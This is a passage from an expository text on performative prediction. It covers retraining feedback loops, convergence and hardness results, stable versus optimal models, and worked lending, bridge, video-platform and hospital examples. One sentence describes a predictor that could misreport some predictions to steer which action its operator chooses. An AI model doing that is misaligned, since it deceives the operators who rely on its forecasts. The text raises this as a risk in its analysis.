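The ratio εβ/γ is an upper limit on the size of the loop's gain. Retraining cuts an error to a thousandth of its original size in 10 rounds if the gain is 0.5, 66 rounds if it is 0.9, and 688 rounds if it is 0.99. For a lender that retrains every quarter, that takes 2.5, 16.5 and 172 years respectively, so a guarantee of convergence may have little practical value when the ratio is close to 1.

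The theorem also assumes that each retraining uses the whole distribution, not a sample. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a small region around the stable model and stays there, but their proof requires the ratio to be below 1/2. The number of samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

### What happens when the condition fails

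Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss is the squared error, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining sets θ to the last outcome.

| Sensitivity ε | θ after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.71 | 6.51 | settles at 10 |
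| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | grows forever |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.75 | 113 | grows forever |

The loops in the table all start at θ = 0. At ε = 1 there is no stable point. At ε = 1.5 there is one, at −2, but retraining moves the model away from it, whether the model starts above or below −2.

Strong convexity matters just as much, because without it retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it is not strongly convex. It is lowest at θ = −1 when y is positive and at θ = 1 when y is negative, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small the positive number ε is.

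The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, because sensitivity measures every change in the data, including changes that don't alter which model is best. For example, if a model can fit each type of applicant separately, a large shift in the mix of types doesn't change the fit.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated lending with real credit records for 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Borrowers responded to each new model by adjusting three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and ε controlled how far they moved. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for values of ε below about 0.02. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values, including some above that limit, and failed to converge when ε was large. Because the borrowers' reactions followed an assumed formula, the simulation tests the theorem but provides no evidence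 about how sensitive actual borrowers are.

### Why thresholds are the hard case

A threshold can break any limit on how sensitive the data are to changes in the model. Suppose a school offers tutoring to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%. A student who scores 60.1% gets no tutor, but if retraining lowers the score to 59.9%, the student gets one and perhaps a much better chance of graduating. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a jump in graduation rates at a cut-off in Wisconsin's public schools, and they regard thresholds as a common reason for distribution maps to be discontinuous.

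The jump is unavoidable for a single student, but a large population can smooth it out. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the cut-off by 0.01 changes the treatment of 1% of students. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 30 percentage points, the overall graduation rate moves by 0.3 points, a sensitivity of only 0.3. This smoothing fails when many cases share a score. If a crude scoring system gives 20% of students exactly 0.60, moving the cut-off even slightly past that value changes the graduation rate by six points, which no finite sensitivity can describe. Missing labels can cause a similar jump. In the two-type lending example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender's records cover everyone at θ = 0 but only 10% of applicants at any positive θ.

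The extreme case is a system that makes the same prediction for everybody. For example, an app might publish a daily forecast of how full a bridge will be, from 0 to 1. If the forecast exceeds 1/2, all drivers avoid the bridge and the outcome is 0. Otherwise, they all use it and the outcome is 1. The app retrains each night on that day's outcome.

A forecast of 0 fills the bridge, so the next forecast is 1. That empties the bridge, so the next forecast is 0, and the forecasts alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same rule, without the bridge example, to show that a stable point may not exist. The best fit is 0 after any forecast above 1/2 and 1 after any other forecast, so no forecast reproduces itself, and the curve in Simon's graph jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

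If drivers varied more in how they respond to the forecast, there would be a stable point again. Suppose the share who use the bridge falls in a straight line from 100% at a forecast of 0.4 to zero at a forecast of 0.6. A forecast of 0.5 then comes true. But the gain there is −5, so a forecast of 0.51 leads to 0.45, then 0.75, then 0, after which the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 again. A continuous response guarantees that a stable forecast exists, but retraining converges to it only if the response is also gradual.

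### How hard it is to find a stable model

If a loop fails the condition, replacing plain retraining with another method may not make a stable model easy to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small margin. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but for which the known general methods can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would make every problem in the class fast to solve, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

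Their proof builds a difficult population. They choose a loss for which retraining simply sets the new model to the population's response g(θ), so that a stable model is a fixed point of g. Then they take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This has the same fixed points as T. But when λ is small, g(θ) is nearly equal to θ, and the sensitivity is barely above 1. The result holds even for squared error and a response that is linear in θ. If the operator wants a stable model to an accuracy of 0.001, hard cases already exist at a ratio of about 1.07.

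Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on unproved assumptions about PPAD, that any method must refit the model exponentially many times in the worst case.

These results concern models with many parameters. An operator adjusting one threshold can find a stable value by bisection if the population responds continuously. The operator deploys the middle of the range, checks whether retraining would move the threshold up or down, and keeps the half in that direction. Ten deployments narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The bridge app could find its stable forecast of 0.5 this way, although nightly retraining would never reach it.

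### A stable mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result by letting the operator keep a collection of models and draw one at random for each deployment or each case. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

Their theorem uses the idea of regret. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an operator runs any such algorithm, saves all T models and gives each an equal weight, the mixture is stable to within

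regret after T rounds / T.

This holds on average over the random data for every distribution map, including maps that jump.

The proof depends on the algorithm fixing its model in each round before the next data point arrives. The difference in loss between that model and any rival then equals the expected difference, given the deployed model, plus noise that averages to zero. Later models depend on earlier noise, but the running total of the noise is a martingale, so its expected value stays zero however the algorithm uses past results to choose the next model. The rival's expected advantage over the mixture therefore equals, on average, its advantage on the recorded data, which the regret limits. No-regret guarantees already cover an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model, so they also cover a population that reacts to it.

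In the bridge example, retraining on the whole history qualifies, but retraining on the last day alone does not. If the app fits its forecast to the whole history, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, ... and approach 1/2. Over the first 100 days, their average squared error is 0.275, compared with 0.25 for the best constant forecast on the same data, so an equal mixture of them is within 0.025 of stability. If the app retrains on the last day alone, its squared error is 1 every day, and an equal mixture of its forecasts stays 0.75 away from stability no matter how many days pass. An operator who discards old data to keep a model fresh may therefore lose the guarantee.

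The theorem also depends on the loss being convex. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a non-convex example in which every possible mixture is at least 1/4 away from stability. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them.

#### The cost in deployments

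Each round of the basic method requires a new deployment. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Farina and Perdomo's bound for a standard algorithm shrinks like 1.5/√T in convenient units, where T is the number of deployments, so guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. The companion paper notes that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

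The paper's alternative method deploys a model from the middle of the remaining range, estimates the slope of the loss on the resulting data and discards the uphill side. When little of the range remains, it computes a weight for each deployed model. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to d × log(1/accuracy), where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, that expression is about 46, but the actual number also depends on constants and smaller factors. The paper proves that no method can use far fewer deployments when the required accuracy is high.

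If εβ/γ is at most 1, the operator can also average the parameters in the resulting mixture and deploy that one model, which is itself stable. This works even at exactly 1, as long as the parameters have limits. (In the earlier table, the loop with ε = 1 would climb to its upper limit and stop there.)

### What a stable mixture offers a lender

The theorem describes only the average over all the saved models, so a lender's latest threshold may be far from stable and still moving. When a lender retrains on its whole history, each new batch counts for less and the model changes in smaller steps, but those steps can continue forever. With two or more parameters, the model can even circle indefinitely, with each lap taking several times as many rounds of retraining as the one before.

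To use the guarantee, the lender would have to keep its old models in service and pick one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants could then get different answers, an objection that random audits also face. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model that scores them. Farina and Perdomo defend this assumption for schools, where a student reacts to the prediction actually made. The assumption is less convincing for loan applicants who prepare in advance, since they would respond to their chances of facing each model rather than to the one drawn.

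Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. By runaway feedback they mean a loop in which the operator keeps updating the model because it never fits the latest data. Runaway feedback in the strict sense can still end at a stable point, as it does for the two-type lender that refuses 90% of its applicants.

Stability does not imply accuracy either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can be stable and perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, half of all borrowers might default if the lender predicts a 50% risk for everyone, but none might default if it predicts zero risk for everyone. Both predictions are stable and calibrated, but the first cannot distinguish one borrower from another and has a squared error of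 0.25, while the second is always right. A lender that only had data collected under the first prediction would never learn that the second was available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss of all, when each model is evaluated on the data that results from deploying it.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that stable models can also polarise a population and leave one group with a much higher loss than another. Common fairness corrections may fail to fix this and can stop retraining from converging, so the paper proposes corrections that preserve stability. A lender that adds a fairness penalty to a stable model should therefore check whether retraining still converges.

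An operator who sets a single threshold may not need stability. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from a threshold known to be safe and loosens it step by step. With high probability, the risk stays below a chosen limit at every step, and the procedure stops once the risk is close to that limit. This is closer than stability to what a lender with a target loss rate wants, but the lender must already know a safe threshold.

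### Retraining while the world also changes

In the partially performative model of Lee and Zrnic, a share α of the data comes from sources that the model does not affect. This weakens the feedback, and the ratio in the convergence condition becomes

(1 − α) × εβ/γ.

If α varies over time, stability depends on its lowest value. The loop with an outcome of 1 + 1.5θ grew without limit. If half of its data instead comes from an external source with a constant average of 1, the gain falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and θ settles at 4.

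External data help with convergence but can make the stable point move. Suppose it moves by m each round, always in the same direction. This movement acts like the constant bias in the simplest loop, so a model with a gain of k ends up trailing the stable point by up to

m / (1 − k).

If m is 0.01, a model with no feedback trails by 0.01, while one with a gain of 0.75 trails by 0.04. Self-induced drift therefore makes a model slower to follow external drift, even when the loop is safely stable. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the total excess loss grows with the total distance that the stable point travels. A slow trend adds little to the bound, but a stable point that swings back and forth keeps adding to it, even if it ends up where it started.

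Farina and Perdomo extend their own result to data that can depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models. Their guarantee is broader but sets a lower standard for the algorithm, since it compares the sequence of models with the best single model for the whole period. If a recession starts halfway through, no single model will do well in both halves, so matching the best one is a modest achievement.

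### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what a model learns when its own influence is strong. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Let q(x) be the quality of video x, which the platform does not affect, and f(x) its predicted watch time. The average watch time is

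a × q(x) + k × f(x),

where a is the strength of the stable signal and k is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared error gives exactly this expression as the next prediction. If the platform also adds a penalty of δ × f(x)² to discourage large predictions, the new prediction is the same expression divided by 1 + δ. The gain is therefore k / (1 + δ). If its size is below 1, the predictions converge to

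a × q(x) / (1 + δ − k).

Suppose a is 0.1 and k is 0.9, so the model's influence has nine times the weight of quality. With no penalty, the predictions still converge to q(x), but slowly, because the gain is 0.9.

If k is 2, retraining without a penalty diverges. Hardt shows that a penalty of twice the feedback strength is enough to prevent this. With δ at 4, the gain is 0.4 and the predictions settle at q(x)/30, which ranks the videos correctly but is only a thirtieth of their true quality. A platform that promotes its top 100 videos would still choose the right ones, but if it promoted every video with a prediction above 0.5, it would promote none, even if some had a quality of 0.9. Retraining is therefore safer with a quota than with a fixed cut-off, because a quota uses only the ranking.

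Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty can eliminate the equilibria an operator cares about. In Hardt's model, eliminating them may be an advantage. When k is 2, the only stable point without a penalty is −0.1 × q(x), which gives the best video the lowest score. The penalised model ranks the videos correctly, although it is not stable for the original loss.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models, without waiting for convergence. If a video's predicted watch time goes from 1.0 to 1.5 to 1.8 minutes, the changes are 0.5 and 0.3, so the gain is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, and the prediction will settle at 1.0 + 0.5 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.25. But the estimate assumes that nothing else changes. If outside demand permanently added 0.1 before the third model, that model's prediction would be 1.9. The operator would then calculate a gain of 0.8 and a final value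 of 3.5, when the correct figures are 0.6 and 2.5.

The ranking is correct only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt allows it to vary, so videos settle at different multiples of their quality. If a is 0.2 and there is no penalty, a video with quality 0.6 and feedback strength 0.5 settles at 0.24, while one with quality 0.5 and feedback strength 0.8 settles at 0.5. The lower-quality video ranks higher because prominence helps it more.

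A stable signal can also be wrong. In the policing urn model, residents' reports were the stable signal that prevented runaway police allocation. But where reporting is as uneven as in Bogotá, retraining would settle on the pattern of reporting rather than of crime.

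## Performative optimality: choosing a model for the world it creates

Retraining picks the model that best fits the data collected under the current one. It never compares models by the data that each would go on to produce. For that comparison, Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model θ as its average loss after deployment:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ),

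where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on the data point z. The parameters θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution map D. Retraining changes the first and treats the second as fixed. A performatively optimal model has the lowest value of PR(θ) when both change together.

An operator can test a model for stability using the data it already has. Optimality is harder to certify because the operator generally can't tell from those data how another model would perform once deployed, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. But an optimum can exist even when no stable model does. The app whose bridge forecasts alternated between 0 and 1 has no stable forecast, but its optimal forecast is 1/2. With that forecast, everyone uses the bridge and the squared error is 0.25, the lowest possible for a constant forecast.

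### Stable and optimal models compared

Take the two types of borrower again, x = 1 and x = −1, in equal numbers. A borrower defaults with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx, and the model predicts 1/2 + θx. If p is the true probability of default, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, plus the squared gap between p and the prediction. Averaging over both types gives

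PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

When ε is below 1/2, this is lowest at θ = μ / (1 − 2ε). The stable value is μ / (1 − ε). The table uses μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Predicted default rates | 63.3% and 36.7% | 70% and 30% |
| Actual default rates | 63.3% and 36.7% | 65% and 35% |
| Loss from unpredictable outcomes | 0.2322 | 0.2275 |
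| Loss from wrong predictions | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Performative risk | 0.2322 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the types. This makes its predictions slightly wrong, but it also pushes the two default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Half of all borrowers default under either model, but the optimal one concentrates more of the defaults on one type.

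Retraining would move the lender away from the optimum. If the lender fits a new model to data collected at θ = 0.2, it gets θ = 0.15, with an apparent loss of 0.2275. Once deployed, the new model has a loss of 0.2313, which is higher than the loss at θ = 0.2. Each further round of retraining also appears to reduce the loss but raises it after deployment, until θ is back at 0.133.

In this example the gap matters little because the two losses differ by only 1%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal values of θ are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit and γ is the strong convexity of the loss. Here the bound is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.067. When feedback is weak, a lender that uses the stable model therefore has a loss close to the optimal one.

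### Why the optimum can be an extreme

Raising ε to 0.75 takes it outside the range that Perdomo and colleagues allow in their version of the example. Retraining still converges, because the gain is 0.75. It settles at θ = 0.4, where the model correctly predicts default rates of 90% and 10% and has a loss of 0.09.

But 1 − 2ε is now negative, so the curve of PR(θ) opens downward and its lowest point is at an end of the allowed range. The largest θ that keeps predictions between 0 and 1 is 0.5. At that value, the model predicts that every borrower of the first type will default and that none of the second will. The actual default rates are 97.5% and 2.5%, and the loss is only 0.025. Under a model that treated both types alike, the rates would be 60% and 40%.

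Squared error is lowest when outcomes are nearly certain, so a model that can influence outcomes achieves a lower error by pushing their probabilities towards 0 or 1. A lender that knew exactly how borrowers respond, and wanted only accurate predictions, would choose the extreme in a single step. This differs from runaway feedback, in which a small error grows over many rounds. Here, retraining would have stopped before reaching the extreme.

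Perdomo gives a starker case, with one forecast p for a single event. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. Forecasts near 0.5 have an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible here, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both have 0.01. If the event is a loan default, 1% of borrowers default under a forecast of 0 and 99% under a forecast of 1, even though the two forecasts score equally well.

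When predictions are self-negating, the optimum is instead below the stable value of θ. With ε at −0.25, the stable value is 0.08 and the optimum is 0.067. Acting on a prediction makes the two types more alike and harder to predict, so the model with the lowest loss understates the difference between them.

### Ways to search for the optimum

A real lender knows neither μ nor ε, so it can't calculate the performative risk of a model it has never deployed. Every method of finding the optimum therefore has to rely on assumptions, trials on real applicants, or both.

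#### Small trial changes

The simplest method is to change the model slightly, observe the loss and keep moving in whichever direction lowers it. This finds the optimum if the performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped). In the borrower example with ε = 0.75, the risk is not convex because it peaks at θ = −0.2. A search that starts with θ below −0.2 ends at −0.5, where the lender predicts that only the second type will default. The feedback is strong enough to reverse the underlying difference between the types, so the actual default rates are 22.5% for the first type and 77.5% for the second. The loss is 0.225, compared with 0.025 at the optimum.

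*Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that the performative risk is convex if εβ/γ is at most 1/2, which is half the limit below which retraining is guaranteed to converge. The proof also requires "mixture dominance". Roughly, if one model lies between two others, the data it produces must be no harder for any fixed model to predict than a corresponding mixture of the data from the other two.

Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose the outcome is 0.75θ, the loss is θ²/2 − θ × outcome, and θ lies between −1 and 1. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ approaches 0. The performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0, so each round increases it. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1.5, which excludes no allowed model because all of them are within 1 of the stable one.

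For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the feedback is. The loop with an outcome of 1 + 1.5θ grew without limit under retraining, but its performative risk under squared error is (1 + θ/2)², which is convex. A downhill search would find the minimum at θ = −2, the stable value that retraining moves away from.

#### Random models and a regression

With trial changes, the number of data points needed to get within Δ of the lowest loss grows like d²/Δ² for a model with d parameters. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives a two-stage method that reduces this growth to d/Δ if the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, the two expressions equal 1,000,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

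The method assumes the data shift in proportion to the parameters, so that each data point is z₀ + Mθ for some unknown matrix M. The lender deploys a series of randomly drawn models and estimates M by regressing the resulting data on the parameters. It also deploys a model with all parameters set to zero, to collect examples of z₀. It can then simulate the data for any other model and find the one with the lowest simulated loss, without deploying any more models.

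In a simulation of lending, the two-stage method took a few thousand data points, while the method of trial changes had not fully converged after a million. However, the comparison favours the two-stage method because the simulated applicants responded in exactly the proportional way it assumes.

The trials would also be hard to defend in a real bank. The method draws each coefficient from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a given coefficient would have the wrong sign half the time, and some applicants would get better scores for missing payments. The lender could instead make small random changes to its existing model, but the estimate of M would be noisier.

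#### Ruling out models without trying them

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, drop the requirement of convexity. They start from bandit problems, in which a player faces a row of slot machines and learns what each one pays only by playing it. A lender is better informed than the player. After deploying θ, it can calculate the loss that any rival θ′ would have on the same data. Deploying the rival would change the data, but only by a limited amount, so the rival's performative risk must be at least

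loss of θ′ on the data from θ − L × ε × |θ − θ′|.

Suppose the lender in the first example has deployed θ = 0.2, with a loss of 0.23, and is considering θ′ = −0.3, which has a loss of 0.43 on the existing data. With L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the correction is 0.125, so the performative risk of θ′ is at least 0.305. Since this is higher than 0.23, the lender can discard θ′, and probably nearby values too, without exposing anyone to them.

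To do this, the lender must know an upper limit on ε before it starts. If the limit is too low, the lender may discard the best model untested, and if it is too high, the lender can rule out very few models. The search can also take impractically long. In the worst case, the guaranteed gap between the final model and the optimum shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)) over T deployments, where d is the number of model parameters. Halving the gap takes 8 times as many deployments for a single threshold and 4,096 times as many for a model with ten parameters.

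Jagadeesan and colleagues also limit the total excess loss during the search, but that loss measures the lender's prediction errors, not the harm the trials cause applicants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest adding constraints to protect people during exploration, and threshold rules with error guarantees are one way to do so.

#### A model of the response

The fourth approach is to guess the general form of people's response and estimate the details. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse what happens when the guessed form is wrong. The operator deploys a variety of models, fits a response model to the results, and calculates the optimum as if the response model were true. Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra loss is at most twice the sum of two errors. The error from limited data shrinks quickly as data accumulate, but the error from assuming the wrong form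 of response remains however much data the operator collects.

Their example is a forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of an event with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The operator wrongly assumes that the probability is linear in θ, 0.5 + βθ. If μ is 0.1, η is 0.3, and there is plenty of data with forecasts spread evenly over the range, the fitted β is 0.325 and the operator chooses θ = 0.964. The true optimum is also extreme, at θ = 1. The operator's choice has a loss of 0.117, compared with 0.100 at the optimum and 0.194 at the stable forecast. So using a wrong model of how the event responds to the forecast can be much better than using none.

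The general guarantee is weaker. If the response model is right for 95% of people and the other 5% behave arbitrarily, the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 still allows an excess loss of 0.2. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to put confidence intervals around a plug-in optimum, including when several lenders affect one another's applicants. These intervals describe sampling error around the best choice under the fitted response model, so in the example more data would narrow the interval around 0.964, not around 1.

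An operator may be able to avoid new trials by learning from past predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats each recorded prediction as an additional input when modelling the outcome. But a lender's past predictions usually depend entirely on borrowers' features. If risky borrowers always paid high interest, the lender can't use the records to separate the effect of the rate from the effect of being risky. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the method works if the past predictions included suitable randomness, or in some cases if they took only a few distinct values, but its guarantees fail for a continuous score with no randomness.

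### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts. Learning is fitting the data as they are, and steering is changing the data so that they are easier to fit. In the first borrower example, suppose the lender moves from the stable model to the optimal one. The loss on the existing data rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367, so the lender does worse at learning. Borrowers then change their behaviour, which lowers the loss by 0.0067 to 0.2300, so the entire improvement comes from steering.

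Ordinary retraining does not optimize for this improvement, because it treats the data as fixed. But an operator can still end up with a steering model unintentionally. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways this could happen, including economic competition and training methods that select among whole models by their results. A routine live test might also produce one. If a lender tries θ = 0.133 and θ = 0.2 on separate groups of borrowers and keeps whichever predicts better, it will keep the one that makes borrowers more predictable.

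One remedy in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to ask for a separate prediction for each action the operator might take, such as the default rate at 8% interest and at 12%. Each prediction then accounts for how people would respond to that action. This only partly solves the problem, because a predictor could still influence which action the operator chooses by misreporting some of the predictions. Selective labels would make such misreporting hard to detect, because nobody would observe the default rate at the interest rate the operator rejected.

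An operator can gain more by steering when it has more power over the people it scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this performative power, and measure it by the largest average change the operator could cause in those people's data. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two firms offering identical services have none because users can leave. Steering is therefore a greater concern with a dominant platform than with one of many similar lenders.

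### Accurate predictions and bad outcomes

The main objection to minimising performative risk is that low prediction loss does not necessarily benefit anyone. In the example with ε = 0.75, the optimal model is accurate because it has driven one type of borrower into near-certain default.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which people's outcomes depend on one another. Each member of a group can pay to help prevent a disaster, and the group is safe if enough members do. A system publishes a prediction of who will contribute. In the simplest version, everyone believes the prediction, so a person contributes only if the predicted number of other contributors is exactly one short of the number needed. The system then retrains on what people did.

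Suppose a group of 100 people needs 60 contributors. If the first prediction is that exactly 60 particular people will contribute, those 60 do, and the group is safe. If the prediction is that 70 will, nobody's contribution seems necessary, so nobody contributes. The next prediction is then that nobody will contribute, which makes contributing seem pointless, so that prediction keeps coming true. If the first prediction is a coin flip for each person, exactly 60 people are predicted to contribute about 1% of the time. In every other case, the group ends up with no contributors, even though the prediction is perfectly accurate.

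Góis and colleagues prove that retraining for accuracy minimises welfare with high probability in their setting. Choosing a performatively optimal prediction would not reliably help, because the safe and unsafe predictions are equally accurate. The result depends on people trusting the system completely and all reacting at once, so it does not predict how a real group would behave, but it does show that a prediction that leads to disaster can be as accurate as one that prevents it.

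### Replacing the loss

The definition of performative risk doesn't require the loss to measure accuracy. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts squared error with the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The second loss depends only on the outcome, not on how close the prediction was to it.

Suppose a student has a 55% chance of graduating without a tutor and a 75% chance with one. The school gives a tutor to anyone it predicts will drop out. If it predicts that this student will graduate, it has a 45% chance of being wrong. If it predicts that the student will drop out, that chance rises to 75%, because the tutoring works. A school that minimises errors therefore withholds the tutor, while one that minimises 1 − y, where y is 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise, provides it.

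Kim and Perdomo prove that an operator doesn't have to choose one loss in advance, because a single model that predicts the outcome under each possible decision can support near-optimal choices for many losses, even contradictory ones. A school with a limited budget could use the same two predictions, a student's chance of graduating with and without a tutor, to decide whether a 20-point increase is worth the cost. To learn such a model, the school needs data in which it assigned tutors at random. The method also assumes that decisions affect outcomes but not features, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their records to get a better score.

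Adding a penalty on bad outcomes to the loss doesn't change which model is chosen if the operator keeps retraining in the usual way. *Outside the Echo Chamber* points out that such a penalty doesn't depend directly on θ. Retraining treats the outcomes as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every θ.

For example, suppose a lender sets a group's interest rate based on a forecast θ of the group's default rate, and the actual default rate is 0.4 + 0.5θ.

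| Method | Forecast θ | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with or without a penalty | 0.8 | 80% |
| Lowest performative risk, squared error only | 1 | 90% |
| Lowest performative risk, with a penalty of 1 per default | 0 | 40% |

Here, optimising for accuracy is worse for borrowers than simple retraining, and optimising with the penalty (last row) is much better. But the optimum jumps from one extreme to the other when the penalty passes 0.6, so the choice of penalty determines whether 40% or 90% of borrowers default, and no data can establish the right penalty. The lender would also be charging a risk-free interest rate to a group in which 40% default, which it probably couldn't afford. An objective that included the lender's losses on those loans might lead to a different rate.

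The forecast of 0 is also false. Góis and colleagues can raise welfare in their own model by giving up some accuracy, but they rule out deliberately publishing wrong predictions as unethical. A lender can avoid this conflict by choosing the interest rate for its effects and separately reporting an honest forecast of 40% at that rate. Kim and Perdomo's approach separates the decision from the prediction in this way. This separation is harder for election polls or traffic forecasts, where people respond to the published number itself.

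The reply is correct that the mathematics can serve welfare, but an operator must know how people respond and have a reason to use that knowledge for those people's benefit. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* acknowledges that a profit-maximising firm could use the same knowledge to steer people towards its own goals. A lender that earns more from late fees than it loses on defaults could change its model's objective to reward missed payments instead of penalising them, and the same methods would find the model that produces the most late fees.

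## Feedback in hospitals, schools and language-model agents

Hospitals and schools usually want their predictions to change what happens. A hospital predicts which patients may die so that its staff can keep them alive, and a school predicts who may drop out so that it can help them stay. When the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, and the records become misleading data for retraining the model.

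### Two ways a prediction changes its outcome

A prediction is self-defeating, or self-negating, if the response to it prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose 200 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain pattern of blood results, and extra care reduces their death rate from 40% to 10%. The hospital's model issues an alert when the predicted risk of death is above 15%, and doctors give extra care after every alert.

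1. The first model comes from records that predate the alerts, so it predicts a 40% risk. Doctors respond, and 20 patients die instead of 80.
2. The hospital retrains on that year's records, in which 10% died. The new model treats the blood results as harmless and issues no alerts.
3. Without extra care, 80 patients die the next year, and the model after that predicts 40% again.

The hospital alternates between 20 and 80 deaths a year, although its patients never change. If it had kept the first model, it would have had 20 every year. If it retrains on all past records, the alert still switches off, but only every sixth year. After one year without alerts and five with them, the pooled death rate is (40 + 5 × 10) / 6, or 15%, which is no longer above the threshold.

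A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose another group of patients has a 60% chance of dying even with full treatment. The model predicts this correctly, and doctors who consider treatment futile when the predicted risk is above 50% switch these patients to palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. All of them die, so the retrained model predicts a 100% risk. This loop doesn't cycle, because the new records contain nobody from the group who received full treatment, and later retraining therefore can't bring the estimate back down.

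Self-defeating predictions make the records understate the danger to patients who go untreated, while self-fulfilling predictions make them overstate the danger to patients who get full treatment. To correct either error, the hospital would need to know how the same patients would have fared under the other treatment decision. It has no record of this, much as a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused.

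### Retraining after successful warnings

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the self-defeating loop using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston. The patients and their test results were real, but the researchers assumed the model's effects on them.

In their first scenario, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. They split the Boston records into ten periods and trained the model on the first. For the second, they assumed that doctors acted on the warnings and saved a fixed share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. They changed the saved patients' outcomes from death to survival, retrained the model and reset its threshold to catch 90% of the recorded deaths. They repeated these steps period by period.

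Even when doctors saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, the model's specificity (the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm) was 0.27 after the first retraining, compared with 0.44 for a model retrained without any changed outcomes. That means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Averaged over all the rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no changed outcomes, 0.48 when doctors saved 5% of the flagged patients and 0.41 when they saved 50%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected in a self-defeating loop.

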